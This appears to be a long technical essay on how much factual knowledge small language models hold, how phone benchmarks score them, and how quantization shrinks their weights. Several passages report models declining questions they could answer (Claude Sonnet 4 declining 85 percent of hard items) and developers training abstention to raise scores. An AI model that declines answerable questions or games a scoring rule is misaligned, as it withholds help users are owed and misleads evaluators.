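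Two groups have estimated how many bits a parameter can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and calculated how much information the models stored. They found a limit of 2 bits per parameter, even after they quantized the weights.

Morris and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-type models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. As *Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize* explains, they had to separate memorization from general skill, since a model can predict much of an ordinary sentence without having seen it. They compared each trained model with a reference that stood for general skill alone, and counted only the difference as memorized. For web text, the reference was a model trained on a much larger collection, and for synthetic data it was the rule that had generated the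 data. The maximum amount memorized rose in proportion to the number of parameters, however much data they used.

For a model with 9 billion parameters, the two estimates give:

9 billion × 2 bits = 18 billion bits, or 2.25 GB

9 billion × 3.6 bits = 32.4 billion bits, or about 4 GB

A 4-bit copy of the model takes up 4.5 GB, which would leave little room by the higher estimate. The iPhone test of August 2026 measured how much knowledge compressed copies retain.

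It's hard to convert bits into a number of facts, because a model must store which university a year belongs to as well as the year. Lu and colleagues (2024), whose work Li cites, estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorize everything in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. They also found that capacity grows in proportion to size, so a 9B model would have room for about 1 percent of Wikidata.

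All these figures are upper limits. They assume training that repeats each fact many times (100 passes over the data in Lu's case), while a rare fact may appear only once or twice in a real model's training data. Real models also need parameters for grammar and reasoning. Morris's figure counts any memorized text, including exact wording that isn't factual knowledge.

Which facts a small model keeps depends mostly on how often people write them down. A text about a famous bridge, for example, nearly always gives its name but rarely the year it opened. Li tested models on the names and founding years of places and institutions. For the most prominent ones, the models got 73 percent of the names right but only 47 percent of the years. For the most obscure, they got 30 percent of the names and 26 percent of the years right.

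### Inferring a model's size from what it knows

Li's main purpose was to use this reasoning in reverse to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. He wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity and later removed 89 that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. He set the levels by testing the questions on six models of increasing size. A question that a 7B model could answer but a 0.5B model couldn't, such as who composed the Enigma Variations, went into the second level. The founding year of Eliot, Maine, went into the fifth because only a model with about a trillion parameters got it right.

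He then tested 93 open models with 0.135 to 1,600 billion parameters and found that the scores lay close to a line:

percent correct ≈ 24 + 15.9 × log₁₀ (parameters in billions)

Li's published estimates imply a score of 24 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters, plus about 16 points for each tenfold increase in size. This predicts 39 percent for a 9B model and 47 percent for a 27B model. GPT-5 in reasoning mode scored 76.5 percent, which corresponds to about 2 trillion parameters. Li's 90 percent range runs from 0.6 to 6.3 trillion, and even the lower end is 23 times the size of Qwen3.5-27B.

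The range is wide partly because the method is imprecise. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, half of the predictions were off by a factor of more than 1.48. Four of the six models that set the levels came from Alibaba's Qwen family, which may affect how Qwen models score. The first version of the paper gave single estimates for closed models, which two readers found depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. In an online comment posted as bojieli, Li showed that one scoring change moved the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 7.8 to 2.6 trillion parameters, and he conceded that "no single point estimate is honest". The revised version drops the penalty and reports ranges. Scoring changes affected the relation between size and knowledge much less than the estimates for single models.

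The most important result for small models is Li's estimate of how much higher open models of the same size score for each month later they are released.

| Test | Models | Gain per month, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's factual questions | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

Among models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, the test behind many headlines about Qwen3.5-9B, rise by 24 points a year, but the gain on the two tests of plain recall is close to zero. An earlier study had found that the number of parameters needed for a given level of general capability halves every 3.5 months. If that were true of factual knowledge, scores on Li's questions would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

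Alibaba's models show the same pattern on AA-Omniscience. Qwen3.5-4B scored 27 on the Intelligence Index, up from 18 for Qwen3 4B 2507, but it answered 12.8 percent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 12.7 percent for the earlier model. Qwen3.5-9B answered 14.7 percent correctly. That gain is larger than the margin of error, which is under a point on 6,000 questions, but small for a model more than twice the size.

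Li found that total parameters predict the knowledge of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters do, explaining 67 percent of the variation in scores against 41 percent. This would make sense if facts are spread over all the experts. It also fits the Qwen3.5 family, where the 397B model uses only 17 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 27B model, but scored higher on AA-Omniscience (−30 against −42). So "13 times larger" exaggerates how much computation gpt-oss-120b does per token, but it is the right comparison for how many facts the model can store.

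But gpt-oss-120b seems to store fewer facts than its size allows. Jackson and colleagues describe it as about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got 16 percent right, so it appears to be only a few points more accurate than Qwen3.5-9B despite having 108 billion more parameters. OpenAI's choice of training data may be the reason, since a model's size limits how many facts it can store and its training data determines how close it gets to that limit.

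*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports a similar relation for scholarly references, where recall rises with model size and with how well the training data covers the topic. Below a certain size, models fill in a template with an invented reference. The two factors explain about 60 percent of the variation among 16 dense models, a looser fit than Li's.

### Facts a model has stored but can't recall

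*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that missing knowledge isn't always due to a lack of capacity. It separates whether a model has encoded a fact from whether it can recall the fact when asked directly. Large models such as Gemini 3 Pro had encoded rare facts, from little-read Wikipedia pages, almost as often as popular ones, but had much more trouble recalling the rare ones.

If small models also hold facts that they fail to recall, better training could bring these out without adding parameters. The evidence that they hold such facts is thin. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that small models which almost never produce the right author or company founder still give the right name a higher probability than a random wrong one. But it reports accuracy only as "at least 50 percent" across models and subjects, and guessing between two names would also achieve 50 percent.

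Reasoning mode helps models recover such facts a little. Li compared 30 models with and without it. It raised the scores of 18, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points. The gains were largest on questions of medium difficulty, and there was no gain on the most obscure ones.

### Learning to decline

A small model can also avoid wrong answers by admitting that it doesn't know. On AA-Omniscience, a right answer adds one point, a wrong one subtracts one, and declining leaves the score unchanged, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Of Qwen3.5-9B's answers that were clearly right or wrong, only 17 percent were right, so guessing greatly lowered its score.

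Claude 4.5 Haiku shows how much a model can raise its score by declining to answer. It got 16 percent of its answers correct, about the same as Qwen3.5-9B, but its hallucination rate was 26 percent instead of 82, so it scored about −6 instead of −56 on the same questions. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models are more accurate but don't reliably hallucinate less. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored better than some larger models. The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, among the models with the lowest hallucination rates, at 8 percent.

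That version, introduced in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing its scores with the earlier ones. The table shows two open models of about 30 billion parameters on the new version. Artificial Analysis gives all the figures except the share of wrong answers, which can be calculated from the others.

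| | Nanbeige4.3-33B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 29% | 43% |
| Correct | 12% | 17% |
| Wrong | 16% | 24% |
| Hallucination rate | 18% | 29% |
| Score | −4 | −6 |

Nanbeige4.3-33B, released in November 2026, declined 71 percent of the questions and scored higher despite having less factual knowledge. When the two models answered, they were right about equally often, 41 and 40 percent of the time. Both would have scored higher by declining every question, which earns a 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged this flaw in the scoring in 2025, when a model that always declined would have come fourth out of 36.

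The flaw also affects the Intelligence Index, though the latest version reduces it by giving accuracy a weight of 10 percent and the hallucination rate 5 percent. Nanbeige and Qwen3.8 27B each get about 5.3 index points from the test, while a model that never answered would get 5. In version 4, such a model would have got 6.25, more than GPT-5 (high). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader, answers 79 percent of the questions correctly, scores 67 on the test and gets about 10 index points.

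OpenBMB's MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B (December 2026) scored −2, ahead of Qwen3.8 27B. Artificial Analysis calls knowledge a relative strength of the model, but the score alone doesn't establish that, because a model can get −2 by answering many questions correctly or by answering very few at all. The share of correct answers is the better measure of knowledge.

Even that share is too low for a model that declines questions it could have answered. In Li's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15 percent of the fifth-level questions and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85 percent. The overall score fell from 72.6 to 51.1 percent, and Li thinks most of that drop reflects caution instead of lost knowledge. The research group Epoch AI had the same problem with a set of 1,000 short factual questions. According to its *SimpleQA Verified*, models declined at such different rates that in August 2026 Epoch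 AI added an instruction not to abstain and withdrew its earlier scores. Evaluators have to make a model guess to measure what it knows, but they have to let it decline to measure whether its answers are safe to rely on.

### Looking facts up

The other reply is that a phone can search the web, so the model needn't store facts. Microsoft suggested this for Phi-3-mini in 2024. The two replies also complement each other, because a model that detects when it lacks a fact can search only then. Jackson and colleagues recommend models like Claude 4.5 Haiku for this reason.

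They also argue that search doesn't fully replace stored knowledge. A model has to understand the question, including any abbreviations and names, to choose good search terms, and it needs some background knowledge to notice when a result is about something else. They illustrate this with one example chat but don't measure it. AA-Omniscience doesn't allow tools, so we can't tell from its scores how many of Qwen3.5-9B's 70 wrong answers in 100 a search engine would have corrected.

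The best available evidence for a 9B model is indirect. The further-trained Ornith-1.5-9B scored about 15 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B on the web-search test BrowseComp, according to its developer. Search skill, like reasoning skill, can therefore improve without extra parameters. On a phone, though, each page the model reads takes up context, and a context of under 4,000 tokens has room for only one or two short pages.

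## The iPhone test of August 2026

Alibaba's published scores for Qwen3.5-9B come from 16-bit weights, which no phone can hold, and from answers that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. On 24 August 2026, Artificial Analysis and Liquid AI, an American company that makes small models, launched a test under conditions closer to those on a phone. The test runs models with weights of 4 bits or fewer, caps the length of answers, and measures speed and memory on an iPhone 17 Pro. Qwen3.5-9B came fourth, just behind two models about a third of its size. With a one-minute limit per answer, its score fell to 14 out of 100, while the best model scored 47.

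### Five tests and one phone

A model qualifies if it meets the 8 GB rule for phones. According to *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), Artificial Analysis didn't use its Intelligence Index because small models rarely finish the index's long tasks. Nearly all of them score close to zero, so the results don't show which are better. The phone score is instead the plain average of five shorter tests.

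| Test | What the model has to do | Size |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Call the right software tool, use tools over several turns, and decline when no tool fits | 640 tasks |
| IFBench | Follow every precise instruction in a prompt | 294 prompts |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions or admit ignorance | 6,000 questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 198 questions |
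| MATH-500 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 500 problems |

Each model answers every question five times, except those in AA-Omniscience, which it answers once. In the tool test, Artificial Analysis counts it as a failure if a model describes the right call in words but doesn't produce one that an app could execute.

Artificial Analysis generates and scores the answers on servers instead of the phone, using the same compressed file that the phone loads and the same open-source program, llama.cpp. This should make little difference, because the same weights give nearly the same probabilities on any chip. For a much larger model, *Millie 2* reports an average KL divergence of 0.004 to 0.006 nats per token between the probabilities from a data-center chip and those from an iPhone, depending on the compression. By comparison, the KL divergence between the student and teacher in the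 three-token example of distillation was about 0.1 nats.

Liquid AI measures speed and memory with its own platform, Pipette. According to its *Performance Methodology*, the phone reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens and writes 256. Liquid AI times each run from when the prompt goes in until the last token comes out, and reports the mean of five runs. It measures peak memory in a separate run that writes a single token.

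### The launch results

Artificial Analysis scored 41 compressed models, of which 33 ran successfully on the iPhone 17 Pro. The other eight did not, even though they met the 8 GB rule and the phone has 12 GB of memory. The table shows results under the 16,000-token limit for the four leaders and the four other models that Artificial Analysis singled out for speed.

| Model | Score | Time for the 256-token answer | Peak memory |
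|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 21.4 s | 4.0 GB |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 8.0 s | 2.3 GB |
| Ornith-1.0-9B | 62 | over 25 s | 6.9 GB |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning mode | 61 | over 25 s | 6.9 GB |
| Ling 3.0 Tiny | 59 | 5.7 s | – |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | 5.7 s | – |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 45 | 2.9 s | – |
| LFM2.5-230M | 27 | 0.9 s | – |

The four leaders are within 2 points of each other, which is too close to rank them confidently. The differences in speed and memory are much larger. LFM2.5-2.6B is at least three times as fast as the 9B models and uses a third of the memory.

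Memory bandwidth limits a 9B model on this phone to at most 17 tokens per second, and the measured speed of the 9B models agrees with that limit. The slowest model in the test, Falcon-H1R-7B, took 26.7 seconds, so the 9B models took between 25 and 26.7 seconds. If they had spent all of that time writing the 256 tokens, their speed would have been about 10 tokens per second. They spent some of it reading the prompt, so their true writing speed was between 10 and 17.

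Ling 3.0 Tiny and LFM2.5-8B-A1B have about as many total parameters as a dense 8B model, but they answer in under 6 seconds because they are mixture-of-experts models. Liquid AI's *Introducing Pipette* gives LFM2.5-8B-A1B 8.5 billion total parameters and 1.5 billion active ones. The model generated text 2.4 times as fast as Qwen3.5-4B on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra, but needed 5.29 GiB of memory.

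The leading models are good at different things. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3.5-9B scored highest on tool use (77 percent) and GPQA Diamond (79 percent). Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 76 on tool use, 67 on GPQA Diamond and 96 on MATH-500. LFM2.5-2.6B was best at following instructions, with 59 percent on IFBench, and scored above 90 on MATH-500. The mathematics scores are so high that they hardly affect the ranking of the leading models. They may also be inflated, since some earlier small models could recite MATH-500 problems from memory.

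### What 4-bit weights cost

The results also allow a rough check on how much compression hurts a 9B model. In the spring, Artificial Analysis measured Qwen3.5-9B at 80.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, with reasoning mode on and very long answers allowed. The 4-bit copy scored 79 percent with reasoning mode off. The two tests differ in more than compression, but such close scores make a large loss from 4-bit weights unlikely.

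4-bit quantization also seems to preserve factual knowledge. Ornith-1.0-9B, a further-trained relative of Qwen3.5-9B, had the highest share of correct answers on AA-Omniscience at 4 bits, 15 percent. Qwen3.5-9B had answered 14.7 percent correctly at full precision.

Nanbeige4.2-3B lost much more. Its developer, Nanbeige, reports 87.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, 20 points above the phone score. The token limit explains part of the gap, because Nanbeige recommends allowing up to 131,072 new tokens for reasoning. But raising the limit to 64,000 tokens lifted the model's average over the five tests by only about 2 points. Even if the whole gain came from GPQA Diamond, that score would have risen by about 10 points, half the gap. The rest could come from compression, different prompts or answers longer than 64,000 tokens.

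### How the token limit changes the ranking

Artificial Analysis published scores under three limits: 64,000 tokens, 16,000 tokens, and whatever the model can write in one minute on the iPhone 17 Pro.

| Model | One minute | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 47 | 58 | – |
| LFM2-2.6B-Exp | 45 | – | – |
| Gemma 4 E4B, reasoning off | 44 | – | – |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 38 | 63 | 64 |
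| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 18 | 63 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning mode | 14 | 61 | 64 |
| Ling 3.0 Tiny | – | 59 | 66 |

A different model scores highest at each token limit. Qwen3.5-9B hit the 16,000-token limit on 29 percent of its answers, but quadrupling the limit raised its score by only 3 points. One likely reason is that 6,000 of the 7,632 questions and tasks in the set come from AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge. If many of the cut-off answers were to factual questions, more reasoning wouldn't have helped much, because it can't supply a fact the model never stored.

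The 64,000-token limit is unrealistic on a phone. Artificial Analysis points out that such a long context doesn't fit in a phone's memory. Writing 64,000 tokens would also take about 20 minutes at 55 tokens per second, which is fast for this phone, and 76 minutes at Nanbeige4.2-3B's speed.

Nanbeige4.2-3B writes 14 tokens per second, so the one-minute limit allows it 14 × 60 = 840 tokens, or about 850 using the unrounded speed. It writes its reasoning before its answer, so most of its responses were cut off before they reached anything that could earn a point. A 9B model writing 10 to 17 tokens per second has the same problem, with a limit of roughly 600 to 1,000 tokens. The real limits are lower because these figures leave out the time the phone takes to read the prompt.

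Artificial Analysis keeps the 16,000-token limit for its main ranking but suggests that the longest wait phone users will accept may be closer to a minute. That seems right for someone asking an assistant a question, but a longer limit makes sense for background work, such as sorting a folder of documents overnight. Turning reasoning mode off is the obvious remedy for the 9B model, and its scores on tools and science show that it can do well without it.

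Qwen3.5-9B wrote 74.5 million tokens in one pass through the five tests, and Google's Gemma 4 E4B in reasoning mode wrote 5.2 million. If a pass means attempting each of the 7,632 tasks once, Qwen3.5-9B averaged about 9,800 tokens per task and Gemma 4 E4B about 680. At that length, Qwen3.5-9B would take 10 to 17 minutes to write an average answer on the iPhone 17 Pro. It scored at most 2 points higher than Gemma 4 E4B.

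### Gemma 4 E4B, a model designed for phones

Google released Gemma 4 E4B in 2026 as one of two Gemma models meant for phones. Google's *Gemma 4* says the company worked with its Pixel phone team to engineer both models to save memory and battery life.

Google DeepMind lists E4B as having 8 billion parameters in total, but 4.5 billion "effective" ones. Most of the difference is in the lookup tables, which Google calls per-layer embeddings. An ordinary model turns each token into a list of numbers once, at the bottom layer. E4B also has a separate small list for every token at each of its 42 layers, which gives the layer information about the token's identity.

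The size of the tables follows from figures in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens and the tables contain 2.82 billion parameters, so:

2.82 billion ÷ (262,000 × 42) ≈ 256 numbers per token and layer

For each token, the phone therefore looks up 256 × 42 = 10,752 of the tables' 2.82 billion numbers, which adds almost nothing to the data the chip reads. Google lists 9.0 GB of memory for the 16-bit model, which equals 4.5 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, so Google evidently doesn't count the tables as working memory. In Google's phone format, which mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights, the figure falls to 2.3 GB.

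Google also shrank the KV cache. Five out of six layers in E4B attend only to the last 512 tokens, so they can discard older keys and values. Eighteen of the 42 layers reuse keys and values from other layers instead of storing their own. At 8 bits per number, the cache for 32,000 tokens takes 0.14 GB. A typical dense 8B model would need about 2.4 GB at the same precision.

Google trained the model for its low-precision formats using quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model learns to compensate for the rounding errors. The phone test used a standard llama.cpp format instead of Google's phone format, so it may not show the full benefit of this training.

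E4B is still weaker than Qwen3.5-9B on hard questions. Google reports that it scores 58.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, while Alibaba reports 81.7 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. That gap alone would put E4B more than 4 points behind in the five-test average, so it must have made up at least half of that difference on the other tests. Its short answers rarely hit the limit, and Google says it trained the Gemma 4 models on examples that encourage hedging and refusing, which would raise the knowledge score.

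Google also claims in the technical report that the smaller E2B, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, roughly matches its previous-generation Gemma 3 27B despite having a tenth of the parameters.

| Test | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 44.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 58.6 | 42.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 60.0 | 69.4 | 67.6 |
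| MMMLU | 67.4 | 76.6 | 70.7 |

E2B is well ahead of Gemma 3 27B in mathematics and programming, but behind it on the two exams that depend most on knowledge. E4B beats Gemma 3 27B on all five tests. The Gemma 4 models also had reasoning mode on, which Gemma 3 27B lacks. "A tenth" counts only the effective parameters. E2B has 5.1 billion parameters in total, about a fifth of Gemma 3 27B's 27 billion.

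### Nanbeige4.2-3B, which uses its layers twice

Nanbeige4.2-3B has about 4 billion parameters, 3 billion of them outside its embedding tables. Nanbeige calls its design a looped transformer. After a token has passed through all the layers, the model runs the result through the same layers again. According to a user's discussion thread, *Undocumented config params + two questions on loop depth and length-control RL*, the developers trained the model with two passes. This gives it the depth of a network with twice as many layers without storing more weights.

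The price is speed. A phone has to read the weights from memory once for each pass:

3 billion parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 × 2 passes = 3 GB per token

The iPhone 17 Pro's memory bandwidth of 76.8 GB per second limits Nanbeige4.2-3B to about 26 tokens per second, half of what an ordinary 3B model could reach. The measured speed was 14 tokens per second, well below the limit, as is usual. Each pass also keeps its own KV cache, which helps explain why the model needs 4.0 GB when LFM2.5-2.6B needs 2.3 GB. Nanbeige4.2-3B is therefore small in storage, but its work per token is closer to that of a 6B model.

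Nanbeige claims that the model "consistently outperforms larger models", including Qwen3.5-9B, and its model card shows it ahead of the 9B model on all 19 tests listed. The largest leads are on tasks that use software tools, where it scored 44.1 to the 9B model's 29.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 63.6 to 53.1 on SWE-bench Verified. The phone test supports a weaker claim, because the two models were 2 points apart on average and the 9B model was ahead on science when its reasoning was off. The phone test doesn't include long tasks like those on the card, so it can't confirm or refute the largest leads.

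One reason for caution is the card's IFBench row, which lists Qwen3.5-9B at 54.1 percent, just below Nanbeige4.2-3B at 54.6. Alibaba reported 64.5 for Qwen3.5-9B, and Artificial Analysis measured 66.7 on the full-precision model. Either figure would put Qwen3.5-9B well ahead.

### LFM2.5-2.6B and the reward for declining

Liquid AI released LFM2.5-2.6B in the same month as the phone test. *LFM2.5-2.6B* describes training the model on about 34 trillion tokens, then on example answers, and then through on-policy distillation from specialist teachers, as OpenBMB did with MiniCPM5-1B. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the model did office work, research and programming inside real agent programs.

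Liquid AI says LFM2.5-2.6B often outperforms models nearly four times its size. In the company's own table of 12 tests, the model beat Qwen3.5-9B on six and lost on six, doing better at following instructions and worse at mathematics and programming. The table also gives Qwen3.5-9B an unusually low IFBench score, 56.5, so both companies may have run it with unsuitable settings. Liquid AI used a temperature of 0.6 for that test, while Alibaba recommends 1.0 for general questions.

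The model's place at the top of the phone ranking depends on how Artificial Analysis scores knowledge. Half of the AA-Omniscience score is accuracy, and the other half is 100 minus the hallucination rate. LFM2.5-2.6B got 79 for that half, Nanbeige4.2-3B got 33, and Qwen3.5-9B got 24 in one mode and 1 in the other. Since AA-Omniscience makes up a fifth of the average, this half makes up a tenth:

(79 − 33) ÷ 10 = 4.6 points more than Nanbeige4.2-3B

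(79 − 24) ÷ 10 = 5.5 points more than Qwen3.5-9B in its better mode

Artificial Analysis says that Nanbeige4.2-3B, Ornith-1.0-9B and Qwen3.5-9B would all rank above LFM2.5-2.6B on the four tests other than AA-Omniscience. AA-Omniscience would add 10 points to the average of a model that declined every factual question, but it adds about 4 to Qwen3.5-9B's.

Artificial Analysis chose this scoring because it doesn't expect small models to know obscure facts but wants them to decline when they don't know. That is reasonable for an assistant that people will trust with their messages and calendars, but it lets a developer gain several points by training a model to decline, without making it more able at anything else. Liquid AI describes training for this in the related LFM2.5-8B-A1B, with a reinforcement learning stage that rewards the model for abstaining on questions beyond its reliable knowledge.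 One of the specialists behind LFM2.5-2.6B also covered hallucination. The model's card, Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B*, advises against using it for tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

How readily the model declines to answer may also depend on the settings. In Liquid AI's own run, LFM2.5-2.6B scored −29.5 on the usual AA-Omniscience measure, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. With the 21 percent hallucination rate from Artificial Analysis's run, the score could not fall below −21 even if the model got nothing right, so it must have given more wrong answers in Liquid AI's run.

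### Who measured what

Liquid AI has a conflict of interest, since it measures the models' speed on the phones and makes three of the six models that no other model beat on both speed and score. The effect of this conflict is limited because Artificial Analysis chose and ran the five tests and reviewed the method for timing the phones. Liquid AI has published the software, so a competitor could repeat the timings. The measured speeds are also believable because they are below the limits set by memory bandwidth.

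The speed chart's use of a 256-token answer gives LFM2.5-2.6B a less obvious advantage. The model always reasons before it answers, so it will often need far more than 256 tokens, and a user would then wait longer than the 8.0 seconds shown. The same is true of the other reasoning models. The one-minute scores reflect this wait better, and LFM2.5-2.6B drops from 63 to 38 on them.

The average excludes programming, images and languages other than English, and Qwen3.5-9B does well on the last two. It also uses equal weights, so 198 science questions count as much as 6,000 factual ones.

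### Heat and battery

According to Liquid AI's *Device Conditions*, each phone in the test stayed on a charger with a powered cooler clamped to its back, and the software waited until the chip was below 36 °C before each timing. Liquid AI calls the measurements "lab-condition results" and notes that a phone with added cooling doesn't represent the product as sold.

Speeds fall quickly without a cooler. In *iPhone on-device LLM*, Majima ran Gemma 4 E2B at 4 bits on an iPhone 17 Pro for ten minutes without a break, using three programs.

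| Program and part of the chip | Speed at the start, tokens per second | After 10 minutes | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLX, graphics processor | 48 | 18 | 38% |
| LiteRT-LM, graphics processor | 56 | 27 | 48% |
| Core ML, Neural Engine | 33 | 22 | 67% |

The Neural Engine, the part of Apple's chips built for AI, starts out slowest. But Majima found that on a laptop it draws about half as much power as the graphics processor, which would explain why it heats up more slowly. Liquid AI's iPhone timings use the graphics processor. Both programs that ran on the graphics processor in Majima's test lost a quarter of their speed within 40 seconds, so even the one-minute budget is somewhat too generous for an uncooled phone.

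Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, found the same pattern on an iPhone 16 Pro running a 1.5B model. The phone generated 20 answers of 819 tokens each, with a one-second pause between answers. Its speed peaked at 40.5 tokens per second, averaged 25.0 from the third answer to the sixteenth, and settled at 23.7 for the last four.

The battery fell by 5 percentage points over those 20 answers, which took about 11 minutes. At that rate, an hour would use roughly 27 percent of the battery. A one-hour run of the Millie 2 model on an iPhone 18 Pro, unplugged and without a cooler, took the battery from 75 to 40 percent while generating 29,001 tokens. The two models differ enormously in size but drain the battery at similar rates, probably because heat limits how much power a phone can draw for long.

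At that rate, an answer by a 9B model that runs to the 16,000-token limit would take 16 to 28 minutes on the iPhone 17 Pro and use 7 to 16 percent of the battery. If heat halves the speed, both figures double. Qwen3.5-9B hit the limit on 29 percent of its answers, and the user gets nothing from an answer that does.

### Other phones, and changes since August

The iPhone's speeds don't carry over to other phones. Sha ran Gemma 4 E2B through Google's app in June 2026 for *I Tested On-Device AI on Android and iPhone*. An iPhone Air, which also has an A19 Pro chip, generated 51 tokens per second, and a Galaxy S26 Ultra generated 49. A Vivo X300 Pro reached 16, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro Fold reached 10 because the app could use only the Pixel's general-purpose processor. None of the Android phones used its dedicated AI chip. Sha blames the software more than the hardware.

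Pipette doesn't settle the comparison either. Liquid AI's *Limitations and Future Directions* says the Android timings use the general-purpose processor while the iPhone timings use the graphics processor, and advises comparing models only on the same device. Pipette also doesn't yet publish timings for Apple's built-in models, so iPhone owners can't use it to compare a downloaded model with the one already on their phone.

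Liquid AI has since added tests with images and sound to the platform. The list of models now includes Ornith-1.5-9B and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 at 4 bits. According to *Pipette at a Glance*, Liquid AI runs its own quality tests separately from those of Artificial Analysis, and still runs them on a server.

*Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, Artificial Analysis' page of current results, now shows the iPhone 18 Pro by default. Apple says this phone has up to 40 percent better sustained performance than the iPhone 17 Pro, partly because its vapor chamber has three times the surface area for spreading heat. A 9B model could write at most about 26 tokens per second on this phone, or about 1,600 in a minute, which is about a sixth of what Qwen3.5-9B wrote per task in August.

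## Bonsai 27B (July 2026) and one-bit weights

Another way to get a capable model onto a phone is to store a larger model's weights in far fewer bits. On 14 July 2026 PrismML, a startup founded by Caltech researchers, released Bonsai 27B, a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The original takes up about 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, and Bonsai's 1-bit version takes up 3.9 GB, less than Qwen3.5-9B at 4 bits. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) reports that this version keeps 90 percent of the original's average score on 15 benchmarks. But scores that PrismML and Alibaba published separately suggest that Qwen3.5-9B is better at most kinds of task, though not at programming.

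### Rounding weights to a few levels

Quantization replaces each weight with one of a few allowed values. The software divides the weights into small groups and stores one scale for each group, usually at 16 bits. For each weight it then stores only a short code:

weight ≈ scale × code

For example, a group of four weights might be 0.42, −0.18, 0.06 and −0.70. A simple 4-bit method divides each weight by a shared scale and rounds the result to a whole-number code from −7 to 7. It chooses the scale so that the weight furthest from zero gets the code 7 or −7. Here the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10, so the division gives 4.2, −1.8, 0.6 and −7, which round to the codes 4, −2, 1 and −7.

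At 1 bit, the only codes are −1 and +1, so the software stores just the sign of each weight. The scale with the smallest squared error is the average size of the weights, (0.42 + 0.18 + 0.06 + 0.70) ÷ 4 = 0.34. A ternary format also allows a code of 0. Here it is best to set the two small weights to 0 and use the average size of the other two, 0.56, as the scale.

| Original weight | 4-bit | Ternary | 1-bit |
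|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| −0.18 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.34 |
| 0.06 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.34 |
| −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.56 | −0.34 |
| Average error | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The 1-bit format represents weights near zero poorly. The third weight grows from 0.06 to 0.34, so an input that hardly mattered now counts as much as the others. The ternary format can set such a weight to zero, which removes the input's effect.

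### Where 1.125 bits per weight comes from

A 16-bit scale for every four weights would add 4 bits per weight, which would defeat the purpose. Bonsai shares each scale among 128 weights, according to PrismML's model card for the 1-bit version, which squ0sh's *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit* reproduces:

1 + 16 ÷ 128 = 1.125 bits per weight

The file size confirms that the weights are in groups of 128. The language model has 27.3 billion weights, which at 1.125 bits each take up 3.84 GB, close to the advertised 3.9 GB. Groups of 32 would need 1.5 bits per weight, or 5.1 GB. On the iPhone, PrismML uses Apple's MLX software, whose format stores a second 16-bit number for each group. That raises the size to 1.25 bits per weight, or about 4.3 GB.

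A three-valued weight carries log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, and the ternary version in theory needs 1.71 bits per weight, or 5.9 GB in total. But current software stores each value in 2 bits, and PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* lists the shipped size as about 7.2 GB. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model that fits on an iPhone* lists 8.49 GB for the MLX version. The 5.9 GB in PrismML's announcement is a target for future software.

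Conventional builds also take up more space than their names suggest. The "4-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B that PrismML tested averages 5.2 bits per weight, and the "2-bit" one averages 2.8.

Larger groups save space but lose accuracy, because one unusually large weight stretches the scale for the rest of its group. *Mirai's Qwen3.5-9B Medium Quantization* describes a 4-bit version of the 9B model with groups of 32. Each group has a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit offset, which shifts the range of codes when the weights are not centered on zero. The total is 4 + 20 ÷ 32 = 4.625 bits per weight, or about 5.2 GB for 9 billion weights. Mirai Labs also mixes the weights mathematically before rounding them, which reduces the number of outliers.

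### Rounding after training or during it

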